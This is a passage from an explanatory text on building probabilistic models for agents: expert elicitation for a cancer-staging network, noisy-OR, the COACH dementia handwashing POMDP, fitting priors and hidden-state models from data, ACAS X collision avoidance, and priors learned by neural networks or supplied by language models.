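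The hospital's own records covered only 156 patients, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands, and had no information on 13 of the variables. Some combinations of features occurred in only a handful of patients. For example, three of the five patients who could not swallow any food had lost more than 10% of their weight, which puts the probability of that weight loss in such patients at 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1. The team kept the records for testing the network and asked the specialists for the probabilities.

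The team spent more than a year, on and off, trying the usual elicitation methods without success. The specialists found mathematical notation confusing and could not remember what each side of the bar in P(A | B) meant. When asked to mark several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks evenly because it looked neat. Lotteries were too distasteful and too slow.

### Asking in words, 150 times an hour

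The team then wrote each probability as a short question about one patient. A typical question was how likely a tumour of a certain shape, less than 5 cm long, was to have grown into the muscle layer of the oesophagus but no further. Each question had a vertical scale beside it, marked with words and numbers. The specialists spread out all the questions about the same kind of patient on a table, answered the easiest first, and divided the remaining probability among the others.

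With this method, the two specialists together supplied 150 to 175 probabilities an hour and finished in five interviews of about two hours each. The team spent another 12 to 15 hours on each interview, preparing the questions and processing the answers. According to the team's earlier account, *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013, first published in 1999), the team told the specialists that rough answers would do, because a sensitivity analysis would later show which probabilities needed more care.

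The specialists also came up with a shortcut of their own. After giving probabilities for one shape of tumour, they said that patients with another shape were "10% worse off". The team took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth of invasion would have been one level deeper. If the probabilities of the four depths are x₁ to x₄ for the first shape, then those for the second are:

y₁ = x₁ − 0.1x₁

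y₂ = x₂ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₁

y₃ = x₃ − 0.1x₃ + 0.1x₂

y₄ = x₄ + 0.1x₃

For example, probabilities of 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.18, 0.38, 0.31 and 0.13. Such trends supplied 241 of the 900 probabilities. The patient records contained enough data to check 23 trends. Only nine matched the records, although many of these groups had too few patients to draw firm conclusions.

The specialists' answers for 368 individual probabilities could also be checked against the records. For 250 of them (68%), the answer fell inside the 95% confidence interval calculated from the records. Perfect answers would have fallen inside about 95% of the time. The intervals were also wide, averaging 0.25 in length, so many of the answers were some way off.

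### What the staging test measured

To test the network as a whole, the team entered each patient's symptoms and test results and compared the most probable of six cancer stages with the stage in the patient's record. The two matched for 80 of the 156 patients, or 51%.

The specialists then went through all the records, including those of patients the network had staged correctly. They decided the recorded stage was wrong for ten patients. For some others, the record combined findings from before surgery with a stage that surgeons had established afterwards. Many records stated whether the cancer had reached certain lymph nodes without naming the test that showed it, so the team could not enter this information. The team corrected the records, added three variables for missing tests, and ran the comparison again. This time the network matched the record for 132 patients, or 85%.

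This suggests that a network built with rough probabilities from ten hours of interviews can reproduce most of a hospital's diagnoses. But the team changed both the network and the records after seeing the first results, and then tested on the same patients, so the network might do worse on new ones. The improvement from 51% to 85% came from better records and extra variables, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the elicited probabilities. The test also considered only which stage the network rated most probable. A network that gave the correct stage a probability of 0.4 could score as well as one that gave it 0.95, though the difference may matter a great deal to a doctor choosing between surgery and a milder treatment. Van der Gaag and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary, and it did not cover the effects of treatment, which the network was ultimately meant to predict.

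### Experts agree more on order than on numbers

A network built with one or two experts may not reflect what others in the field think. The Dutch group checked this with a second network, which estimates the probability that pigs on a farm have classical swine fever, a contagious viral disease that is hard to recognise early. A single Dutch expert had supplied all of its probabilities, more than 1,100 in total. In *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues put some of the same questions to 38 pig experts and vets in six other European countries.

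One question was how likely a pig in the early stages of swine fever, with no other infection, is to have tear marks from inflamed eyes. Answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.95 and averaged 0.58. The Dutch expert had said 0.29. Even within one country, seven experts gave answers from 0.15 to 0.79.

The experts agreed much more about which probabilities were larger. In three further questions, the researchers asked about tear marks in pigs that also had an intestinal infection, a respiratory infection, or both. They expected the probability to rise in that order, or at least not to fall, and it did for 18 of the 29 experts who gave all four numbers (62%). Random answers would produce this order only about one time in 24. On a simpler pair of questions, 28 of 29 experts (97%) said snivelling was more likely in a pig with an infected upper airway than in one without. That agreement is less impressive,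 because half would have got it right by chance and the answer is close to common sense.

A poor translation may explain some of the spread. In one country, the average answer to the first question was only 0.21, and a recording of the session suggested that the experts might have estimated the probability of *not* seeing tear marks. But that country's averages still rose in the expected order, which would not have happened if everyone had answered the opposite question.

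Designers can use this kind of agreement as a qualitative constraint, a rule about the order of probabilities that leaves their values open. For the tear marks, it is

P(no other infection) ≤ P(intestinal) ≤ P(respiratory) ≤ P(both),

where each term is the probability of tear marks in a pig with swine fever and the infection in brackets. A designer can then reject or adjust any table that breaks the rule. Van der Gaag and colleagues suggest that experts first agree on the order, and then give the numbers in that order, starting if possible from one reliable value. The constraint can't replace the numbers. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 satisfy it, and so do 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but an agent that acts when a probability exceeds one half would behave quite differently with the two sets.

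### Noisy-OR

A designer can also assume a formula for a whole table, so that experts need to supply only a few of its entries. The best-known formula is noisy-OR, which suits an effect that has several possible causes, each able to produce it alone. It assumes that each cause that is present has a fixed probability of producing the effect, and that the causes succeed or fail independently. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

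P(effect) = 1 − (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

The product includes a factor for each cause that is present. The number q₁ is the probability that the first cause produces the effect, and so on. The leak, q₀, is the probability that something outside the model produces the effect.

Suppose a hospital robot may be late because the lift is busy (q₁ = 0.5), the corridor is crowded (q₂ = 0.4) or its battery is low (q₃ = 0.2), and the leak is 0.1. The designer can calculate all eight rows of the table from these four numbers.

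| Lift busy | Corridor crowded | Battery low | Calculation | Probability of being late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.55 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.46 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.64 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.57 |
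| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.78 |

With ten causes, the full table has 1,024 rows, but noisy-OR needs only 11 numbers. The questions are also easier, because experts imagine one cause at a time. The facilitator has to be careful, though, because the experts' answers include the leak. An expert who is asked how often the robot is late when only the lift is busy should answer 0.55, and the designer has to work back from that to q₁ = 1 − 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

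A noisy-OR table automatically satisfies the qualitative constraint that an extra cause never makes the effect less likely. The formula gives wrong answers when causes cancel or reinforce each other. If two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, noisy-OR with no leak gives the combination a risk of zero.

### COACH, a handwashing assistant

The cancer and swine fever networks give advice that a person can ignore, but COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home) acted on its own probabilities. Researchers in Canada and Scotland developed it to help people with dementia wash their hands without a caregiver standing beside them. A camera above the sink tracked the hands and towel, and the system used a POMDP to choose whether to wait, play a spoken or video prompt, or call a caregiver.

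Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, specified this POMDP by hand, building on two earlier versions. It had 207,360 states, 25 actions and 198 possible observations. That is far too many for a full transition table, so the designers described each state with nine variables, including the current step, what the person was doing, their level of dementia, and how well they responded to prompts. They specified how each variable depends on a few others. For example, if a person's hands move from the tap to the sink, the model gives some probability that the water is now on. That probability is lower if COACH has just told the person to use the soap, because they may have left the tap to follow the prompt.

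In simulations where the model was exactly right, the POMDP's plan earned an average reward of 4.8. Simple hand-written rules that used the same beliefs earned 4.6, and the difference was not statistically significant. With real users, the POMDP earned an average of 3.74, nearly 80% of the simulated value, which Hoey and colleagues take as a sign that the model was fairly accurate. But that average covers only six people, whose individual results ranged from 0.51 to 11.77, and it relies on one person's judgement of what was happening in the videos.

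In *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues report the effect on those six people, who lived in a care home in Toronto. Each washed their hands once a day on 40 weekdays, and the researchers switched between a caregiver's help and COACH every ten days. When the five people with moderate dementia used COACH, they completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without a caregiver, compared with 4.4 otherwise, and needed 66% fewer interactions with the caregiver. Their performance fell when the researchers took COACH away and recovered when they brought it back, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. The sixth person, who had severe dementia, completed more steps but needed as much help as before. Mihailidis and colleagues consider the group too small to show how well COACH would work more widely.

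COACH gave 147 correct prompts and 152 unnecessary ones. Of the unnecessary prompts, 107 told people to use the soap, and 59 of those came after they had finished washing. The researchers traced this to the designers' decision to let COACH's belief drift slowly back towards the start of the task, in case it had wrongly concluded that someone had finished. Suppose a model gives a 5% probability, at each update, that a person who has finished is back at the beginning. If the camera can't tell the two situations apart, the agent's belief that the person has finished drops to 0.95, then 0.90, and is below one half after 14 updates. People who took a long time to dry their hands therefore heard a prompt to start again. Some were confused or annoyed, and one told the machine to shut up. The designers planned to end the session once the belief that the hands were clean and dry passed a threshold.

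### Generating a model from a table

The handwashing model took over six months to write, and a new task such as brushing teeth would have needed its own model. In *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems*, Grześ, Hoey and colleagues tried to let people with no training in POMDPs build these models. The designer watches videos of people doing the task and fills in a database. Each row describes a situation, the action that should come next, and the mental abilities it requires, such as recognising that the tap is off. Software then turns the database into a POMDP.

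The designer supplies four probabilities for each ability: the chance of gaining it and the chance of losing it, each with and without a prompt. In a handwashing model by an electrical engineer, someone who fails to recognise that the tap is off has a 50% chance of recognising it at the next step without a prompt and a 95% chance with one. Someone who does recognise it has a 10% chance of losing that ability without a prompt and a 5% chance with one. If people can reasonably do two things next, the designer also enters how likely each is. The engineer put the chance of turning on the tap first at 65% and of using the soap first at 35%. The software flags such overlaps, which designers easily miss.

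A biomedical engineer used this method to model a factory packing task in about six hours, producing six POMDPs with about 5,000 states each. Comparing this with the six months for the original COACH slightly overstates the time saved, since COACH's designers also had to work out what such a model should contain. The method saves time by fixing most of the structure in advance, but the designer still has to find or guess the remaining numbers. The handwashing model uses the same 95% and 5% for prompts about all six abilities.

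The model's structure can be wrong too. It assumes that people skip a step only because they lack an ability, but one woman in the COACH trial regularly answered the soap prompt with "No thank you, I don't want to". Restoring her ability to recognise the soap would not have helped.

Grześ and colleagues tested the models in simulation, and tested the handwashing model with the engineer acting as a person with dementia. These tests can reveal behaviour that the designer didn't intend. In one simulation, the system gave an extra prompt although it was 93% sure that the person had finished, and the engineer stopped this by raising the cost of that prompt from 0.5 to 0.55. But a designer who plays the user can't discover whether real users behave as the designer expects. Adjusting a cost until the behaviour looks right may also hide a wrong probability.

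### Asking for the right action

Someone who can't put a number on a probability may still know what the agent should do. *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement* (Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy, 2012) uses this knowledge through policy queries, in which the agent asks an expert what to do. The agent begins with many possible POMDPs, each weighted by how probable it is. Before acting, it calculates each action's expected loss, which is the weighted average, across the models, of how much worse the action is than the model's best action. If the lowest expected loss is greater than the penalty for asking, the agent asks the expert. It then reduces the weight of models whose best action differs from the expert's answer.

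Suppose the agent in the tiger problem gives equal weight to listening accuracies of 0.85 and 0.65. It has heard two sounds from the left, and can open the right-hand door or do nothing.

| | Payoff of opening if accuracy is 0.85 | Payoff of opening if accuracy is 0.65 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right-hand door | +6.7 | −14.7 | 7.4 |
| Do nothing | +6.7 forgone | −14.7 avoided | 3.3 |

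If a question carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask. If the expert tells it to do nothing, the agent multiplies the first model's weight by 0.3 and the second's by 0.7, because it allows for a 30% chance that an answer is misleading. After three such answers in the same situation, ignoring what the sounds themselves reveal about accuracy, the first model's weight is about 7%. The expected loss of doing nothing is then about 0.5, so the agent stops asking.

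Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested the method on six standard problems with between 2 and 26 states, including the tiger problem. Agents that could ask questions generally did well from the start and asked less often as they learned. Those that couldn't usually did worse, although on one problem they had nearly caught up by the end. As with beliefs inferred from past decisions, many combinations of rewards and probabilities can explain the same answer. Inferring the rewards from the answers alone started to become impractical on problems larger than these.

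The expert in these tests was a program that had solved the true model. A human expert would have to work out the best action from everything the agent had done and observed so far, and the study did not test how well people can do that.

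## How are an agent's beliefs fitted from data?

A designer can estimate how often a microphone errs by testing it and counting the errors, instead of asking an expert. This still takes judgement, because the designer chooses what to count and which prior to start from. If the agent can't observe the true state of the world, the designer may have nothing to count directly.

### Counting with a prior

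Suppose a designer puts the tiger behind a known door and tests the microphone 20 times. It indicates the correct door 14 times, a frequency of 0.70, but 20 tests leave a lot of doubt about the true accuracy. A Beta distribution can represent this doubt. It has two parameters, α and β, which act like counts of earlier successes and failures, and its mean is α / (α + β). Updating it by Bayes' rule takes only addition:

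Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + successes, β + failures).

This works because the Beta density for an accuracy a is proportional to a^(α−1) × (1 − a)^(β−1), and the likelihood of s successes and f failures is proportional to a^s × (1 − a)^f. Multiplying them adds the exponents.

A Beta(1, 1) prior is flat, which makes every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 14 correct results and 6 errors, it becomes Beta(15, 7), with a mean of 15/22, or about 0.68. A designer who trusts a manufacturer's figure of 85% might start with Beta(85, 15), as if 100 tests had already been run. The same data turn this into Beta(99, 21), with a mean of 0.825.

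These priors can lead to opposite actions. Suppose each agent now plays a new game and hears two sounds from the left. Averaging over the possible accuracies, the agent with the flat prior believes that the tiger is on the left with probability

(15 × 16) / (15 × 16 + 7 × 8) ≈ 0.81.

Opening the right-hand door then has an expected payoff of about −11, so the agent should not open it. The same calculation for the confident agent gives a belief of 0.96 and an expected payoff of about +5, so that agent opens the door. If the microphone's real accuracy were 0.65, the confident agent would need about 300 tests to lower its estimate to 0.70.

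The Dirichlet distribution extends this method to more than two outcomes. It has one parameter per outcome, and the designer again adds each outcome's observed count to its parameter. Suppose a robot tries to move forward ten times. It succeeds seven times, stays put twice and rolls back once. With a starting count of 1 for each outcome, the estimated probabilities are 8/13, 3/13 and 2/13. A transition model needs one such set of counts for every combination of state and action.

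A starting count of 1 can outweigh the data in a large table. If the robot could end up on any of 1,000 squares and the designer has recorded 50 moves, the squares it has never reached get at least 90% of the probability. A starting count of 0.001 per square reduces their share to about 2%.

### Fitting a model when the state is hidden

The microphone test was easy to score because the designer knew where the tiger was. Suppose instead that the designer has only pairs of sounds from 200 games, with no record of the tiger's position. The two sounds came from the same side in 149 games and from different sides in 51. If the accuracy is a, two sounds agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so the designer can estimate a by setting this equal to 149/200, or 0.745.

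Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a general method for such problems. It starts with a guess, uses the guess to estimate the hidden states, and then re-estimates the probabilities as if those estimates were data. Starting from an accuracy of 0.6, the steps are:

1. When two sounds agree, the probability that both are correct is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. When they disagree, exactly one is correct.
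2. The expected share of correct sounds is therefore 0.745 × 0.69 + 0.255 × 0.5, or about 0.64, which becomes the new guess.

Repeating the steps gives 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and eventually 0.85. For a full POMDP, EM uses the observations before and after each moment to estimate the probability of each hidden state at that moment. It then adds up the expected number of transitions between states.

Each round of EM makes the data at least as probable as before, but EM may settle on a local optimum, which is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall. It can also get stuck at a point that isn't an optimum at all, as in the tiger example, where a starting guess of exactly 0.5 never changes. Designers usually run EM from several starting points and keep the best result.

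Trying more starting points can't show which of two equally good fits is correct. A starting guess of 0.4 leads EM to an accuracy of 0.15, which fits the data exactly as well as 0.85 because two sounds agree 74.5% of the time in either case. More pairs of sounds wouldn't help, and statisticians call such a model unidentifiable. An agent that uses the wrong accuracy will open the tiger's door. With only one sound per game, the records would be useless for estimating accuracy, because the sound comes from the left half the time whatever the accuracy is. The designer needs other evidence, such as a few games in which someone looked behind the doors.

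### Learning the model while acting

EM produces a single set of probabilities, and an agent that uses them ignores any remaining uncertainty about them. A Bayes-adaptive POMDP represents that uncertainty and lets the agent keep learning as it acts. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau introduced the idea in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (2007). They add the Dirichlet counts to the hidden state, so each hypothesis pairs a possible state of the world with what the agent's experience would imply about the model if that state were the true one.

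One of their tests used the tiger problem with an unknown listening accuracy. The agent started with counts of 5 correct sounds and 3 wrong ones, which implies an accuracy of 0.625, although the real figure was 0.85. In a simplified version with the same accuracy for both doors, two sounds from the left give these hypotheses:

| Tiger's position | Counts if this is true | Probability | Estimated accuracy |
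|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 correct, 3 wrong | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Right | 5 correct, 5 wrong | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The agent's overall estimate of the microphone's accuracy rises from 0.625 to 0.64, because agreement between sounds is mild evidence that the microphone is good. If the agent later opens a door and observes the payoff, it learns where the tiger was and can settle on one row of counts.

A flat prior worked well enough when the designer knew the tiger's position, but it fails here. An agent that starts with counts of one correct and one wrong sound considers an accuracy of 0.15 as likely as 0.85, so its belief about the tiger stays at 0.5 however many sounds it hears from the left. The designer has to build in an expectation that the microphone is right more often than wrong, or the agent has to open a door to find out where the tiger is.

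Because the counts are part of the state, the planner can weigh learning about the microphone against everything else the agent might do. It may accept a small loss now if a better model will improve later decisions. However, both the counts and the number of hypotheses can grow without limit. Ross and colleagues showed that an agent can cap the counts with only a small loss, and proposed tracking a sample of hypotheses instead of all of them. The agent still learns only the numbers in a model whose structure the designer has fixed, so it could not discover that the tiger paces between the doors.

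### An aircraft model built from radar records

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) applies these methods on a large scale. It tracks nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems likely within about a minute. Its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), projects each aircraft's path in a straight line and applies hand-written rules, whereas ACAS X chooses its advice by calculating with probabilities.

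Close encounters between aircraft are too rare for engineers to test such a system only on real ones, so they generate millions of artificial encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes one such model, built from nine months of data from more than 120 radar sensors across the United States. Software found about 5.2 million candidate encounters, of which 411,867 remained after stricter tests and the removal of events such as formation flights and approaches to parallel runways.

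The model consists of two Bayesian networks. One gives the probabilities of the initial conditions, using 16 variables such as altitude, airspeed and how close the aircraft will come. The other gives the probability of each aircraft's next vertical speed and turn rate, one second at a time. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) that a single table of transitions between complete states would have needed hundreds of millions of probabilities. The network structure reduces this to thousands.

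The team filled in the tables by counting, with a Dirichlet starting count of 1 in every cell. In the lowest altitude layer, 22,504 of 197,960 encounters took place in class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. There are four categories of airspace, so the estimated probability is

(22,504 + 1) / (197,960 + 4) ≈ 0.1137.

With this much data, the prior makes almost no difference, though it matters more for events that never occurred. Between about 18,000 and 29,000 feet, none of the 7,718 encounters was in class B airspace, but the formula still gives it a probability of 1 in 7,722. The team wanted to avoid probabilities of zero so that the model could produce plausible events missing from the records. But class B airspace doesn't exist at that height, and the method adds the same starting count to impossible events as to those that haven't happened yet.

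The data also helped determine which variables the networks should connect. Kochenderfer and colleagues scored each candidate network based on its probability given the radar records. The score averages over all the values that the network's tables could take, so extra connections lower it unless they greatly improve the network's fit to the data. The best transition network had 7,200 parameters, and networks with 288 and 43,200 scored worse. Engineers limited the search by allowing at most five arrows into any variable and fixing the order in which groups of variables could influence one another.

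Even the measured part of the model depended on judgement. Radars record a position every 5 to 12 seconds, so the team interpolated the second-by-second movements and chose how much to smooth them. It also chose how to divide speeds and turn rates into ranges. Some pilots in the records may already have been following TCAS advice, and the team couldn't identify or remove those cases. It expected the resulting bias to be small because pilots in the United States often did not respond to that advice.

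### What ACAS X itself believes

The radar-based encounter model is used mainly to test ACAS X, whose own beliefs about how aircraft move come from a much simpler model. Kochenderfer (2011) describes a prototype in which each aircraft that isn't following an advisory changes its vertical speed at random every second. The accelerations are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 3 feet per second squared. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that ACAS X still assumes normally distributed accelerations for the other aircraft.

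Engineers chose the figure of 3, although Kochenderfer notes that they could estimate it from radar data. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) used 1 in an earlier example. Over 20 seconds, random accelerations alone give an aircraft's altitude a standard deviation of about 50 feet if the figure is 1 and about 155 feet if it is 3. Engineers count an encounter as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so the two figures can give very different probabilities of one.

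The prototype's other numbers also came from a mixture of evidence and judgement:

| Part of the system | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in the encounter model | Counts from 411,867 encounters | Measured by radar, after filtering and smoothing |
| Random vertical acceleration | Standard deviation of 3 ft/s² | Chosen by engineers |
| Pilot's response to a first advisory | 1/6 chance each second | Chosen to give an average delay of 5 seconds, as TCAS assumes |
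| Error in measured distance and direction | Standard deviations of 50 ft and 10° | Based on the existing TCAS sensor |
| Cost of an advisory | 0.01, where a near collision costs 1 | Chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" |

The last row is a utility, so it could not have been estimated from radar records. It implies that an advisory is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than about one percentage point. The pilot's response can be observed, and Kochenderfer suggests using radar records of aircraft with TCAS to model it more realistically. Simulations with different response models have tested how much the assumed response matters.

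### From sensor readings to advice

ACAS X updates its beliefs about the aircraft's positions and speeds every second, using new measurements and its models of aircraft movement and sensor error. It does this in the same way as the corridor robot, except that positions and speeds vary continuously. It stores its belief state as a set of weighted samples.

In the prototype, the belief state also includes the pilot's response to advisories. Just after an advisory to descend, the system assigns a probability of 1/6 that the pilot is following it. That probability rises if the aircraft's vertical speed begins to change as instructed. In one simulated encounter, it reached 0.9 ten seconds after the pilot started to respond to a stronger advisory.

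Solving a POMDP of this size exactly is impractical, so the engineers do most of the computation in advance. They first assume that the system will always know the true state, and divide the possible states into a grid. The prototype's grid had 8.7 million points, covering the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft meet, and the current advisory. A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision, one second at a time, and stores the expected cost of each action in a table. That cost is the action's immediate cost plus the average cost of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) gives the computing time as about ten minutes on a desktop computer and the table's size as about 300 megabytes.

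In flight, the system looks up the cost of each action in every state that it considers possible, and averages these costs using its current beliefs. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft will pass safely and a 40% chance that it is on a dangerous course, with these costs:

| | Safe course | Dangerous course | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisory | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Descend | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.014 |

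ACAS X would advise the pilot to descend. A system that acted only on the most likely state would give no advice.

This shortcut accounts for uncertainty about the present but assumes that the uncertainty will disappear a second later. An agent using it would never choose an action that only provides information, such as listening for the tiger, if that action carried a penalty and waiting did not. Kochenderfer expected the shortcut to work well for collision avoidance because the choice of advisory has little effect on what the sensors reveal.

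### Test results and approval

In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. The engineers had adjusted the system through six rounds of tests using the same types of models and data, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

ACAS X did worse than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, issuing about 37% more advisories (10,363 compared with 7,580). These aircraft fly close together on purpose, and the engineers had not explicitly included such approaches in the model they used to calculate the table. Under the model's assumptions, an aircraft on one approach could easily drift into the path of an aircraft on the other. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest treating these approaches separately, which may require additional information from the other aircraft.

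The version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, went through two major flight tests, with 279 scripted encounters in total, and a nine-month evaluation in normal operations. By October 2025, according to Katz and colleagues, standards bodies had published its technical specification as DO-385A, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had issued an order, TSO-C219, on how manufacturers can build compliant equipment. TCAS was still the mandated system, and the two systems will share the airspace for a long time.

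Under the approved process, engineers can revise the original estimates. ACAS X needed 15 months of repeated testing and adjustment before approval, and aircraft automatically broadcast each advisory so that regulators and researchers can look for problems. Engineers can then calculate a new table without rewriting the system's code. Katz and colleagues note that there may be too little data to build an encounter model for new types of aircraft, so engineers must again rely on experts.

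### Setting a neural network's prior with training tasks

A designer can give a neural network a prior by writing a program that generates its training tasks. The distribution of those tasks serves as the prior, which the designer can't enter into the network directly. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples.

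For the microphone, the program would repeatedly pick an accuracy at random, simulate 20 tests, and have the network estimate the probability that the next sound is correct. If the program picks accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, the next sound will be correct in about 68% of the simulated runs that had 14 correct sounds out of 20, which matches the answer from the Beta(1, 1) prior. If it draws accuracies from Beta(85, 15) instead, the figure is 82.5%. A network that learns these frequencies makes the same predictions as Bayes' rule without being given the formula.

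Training pushes the network towards these frequencies through the log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. Let θ be a task, D the observations so far and x the next observation. When the designer samples tasks from p(θ), the frequency of x after D is

p(x | D) = Σθ p(x | θ) × p(θ | D).

This is the Bayesian prediction with p(θ) as the prior. If the network predicts q(x | D), its average loss after D is

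−Σₓ p(x | D) log q(x | D)

= −Σₓ p(x | D) log p(x | D) + Σₓ p(x | D) log [p(x | D) / q(x | D)].

The first term on the second line doesn't depend on the network. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The network therefore minimises its average loss by giving the Bayesian prediction. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and an expert scored by such a rule has a reason to report honestly by the same argument.

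The result holds for a perfectly trained network, and a real one may fall short. Small errors add little to the loss. After 14 correct sounds out of 20, predicting 0.70 instead of 0.68 raises the average loss by about 0.0008. Errors on rare observations matter even less, because the designer averages the loss over all the simulated runs. With accuracies drawn from Beta(85, 15), a run with exactly 8 correct sounds out of 20 occurs about once in 27,000 simulations. Bayes' rule gives 0.775 for such a run, but the network has trained on few of them.

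### How closely do trained networks follow Bayes' rule?

Researchers can check a network against the exact Bayesian answer on problems where that answer is known. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues did this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using prediction tasks and bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved much like exact Bayesian agents, and the internal states of the two carried similar information, so each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

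*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name prior-data fitted networks for models trained in this way on simulated data sets. The paper's networks almost exactly reproduced the predictions of Gaussian processes, which model unknown curves and have Bayesian predictions that are easy to calculate. On some harder problems, the networks were more than 200 times faster than existing approximate methods. Once trained, such a network needs only one pass through the data, which would suit an agent that has to update its beliefs quickly.

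*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on problems that they could not solve by memorising answers. One of the problems was to track a hidden state. The transformers matched the exact posteriors to within about a thousandth of a bit, while simpler networks of similar size did far worse, so a network's design matters as well as its training tasks.

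These results are strongest for tasks like those used in training. If a designer trains a network only on microphones with accuracies between 0.5 and 1, then connects one that is wrong 80% of the time, the network's predictions are hard to foresee. An exact Bayesian agent with a prior limited to that range would never predict an accuracy below 0.5. The network might do the same, or it might follow the observed frequency and predict about 0.2. Its training included almost no runs with so many errors, so minimizing the log loss barely constrained its predictions for them.

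Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). They trained transformers to predict the outputs of linear equations from a few examples, and varied the number of different equations used in training. With few equations, the networks behaved like Bayesian agents that considered only those equations possible, and failed on new ones. Above a certain number, they also did well on new equations, behaving as if their prior covered every possible equation even though they had trained on a finite number.

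These more flexible networks departed from the exact Bayesian answer for their training set, which gives any equation outside that set a probability of zero. This helped in the experiment because the new equations came from the same broad family as the old ones. But it also means that the list of training tasks doesn't fully determine a network's prior. Two networks trained on tasks from the same family may treat an unfamiliar case differently, and a designer has to test them on such cases to find out.

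## Can language models supply the probabilities?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text that include medical papers, price lists and engineering manuals. They can answer in seconds the kind of questions that cancer specialists needed hours of interviews to answer. Designers either ask a language model for the numbers in a probabilistic model they have already designed, or ask it to write the whole model as a program.

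### A prior from a prompt

Most research on the first approach uses linear regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. Suppose a hospital robot predicts how long a delivery will take from the distance, the number of people in the corridors and the number of lifts on the route. Twenty recorded deliveries leave a lot of doubt about the three coefficients, so a good prior would help. The designer gets one as follows:

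1. Rescale every variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A coefficient of 0.5 for distance then means that one extra standard deviation of distance lengthens the delivery by half a standard deviation.
2. Describe the task and the variables to the language model, and ask for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient.
3. Use each pair of numbers as a normal prior. A mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 put 95% of the probability between about 0.2 and 1.0.
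4. Update the prior on the recorded deliveries by Bayes' rule.

The answer may depend on how the designer words the question. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, therefore ask it in 100 ways. A language model rewrites each of the two parts of the prompt ten times, and the method uses every pairing. The prior for a coefficient θ is a mixture of the 100 answers:

p(θ) = π₁ N(θ; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π₁₀₀ N(θ; μ₁₀₀, σ₁₀₀²)

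Here N is the normal distribution, and the weights π are random numbers that sum to 1. This is a linear pool, so the prior is broad when the answers disagree.

Capstick and colleagues tested the method on private data from 78 people with dementia, which the language models could not have memorised. The task was to detect urinary tract infections from home sensors, using 371 days for which clinicians had confirmed whether the person had an infection. Priors from each of three language models gave more accurate predictions than a standard normal prior (mean 0, variance 1), however many labelled days the researchers used. With about 15 labelled days, the method matched the peak accuracy that the standard prior reached 220 days later in the study. Experts could also add knowledge in ordinary sentences, such as that people with an infection get up more at night, and the priors moved in the expected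 direction.

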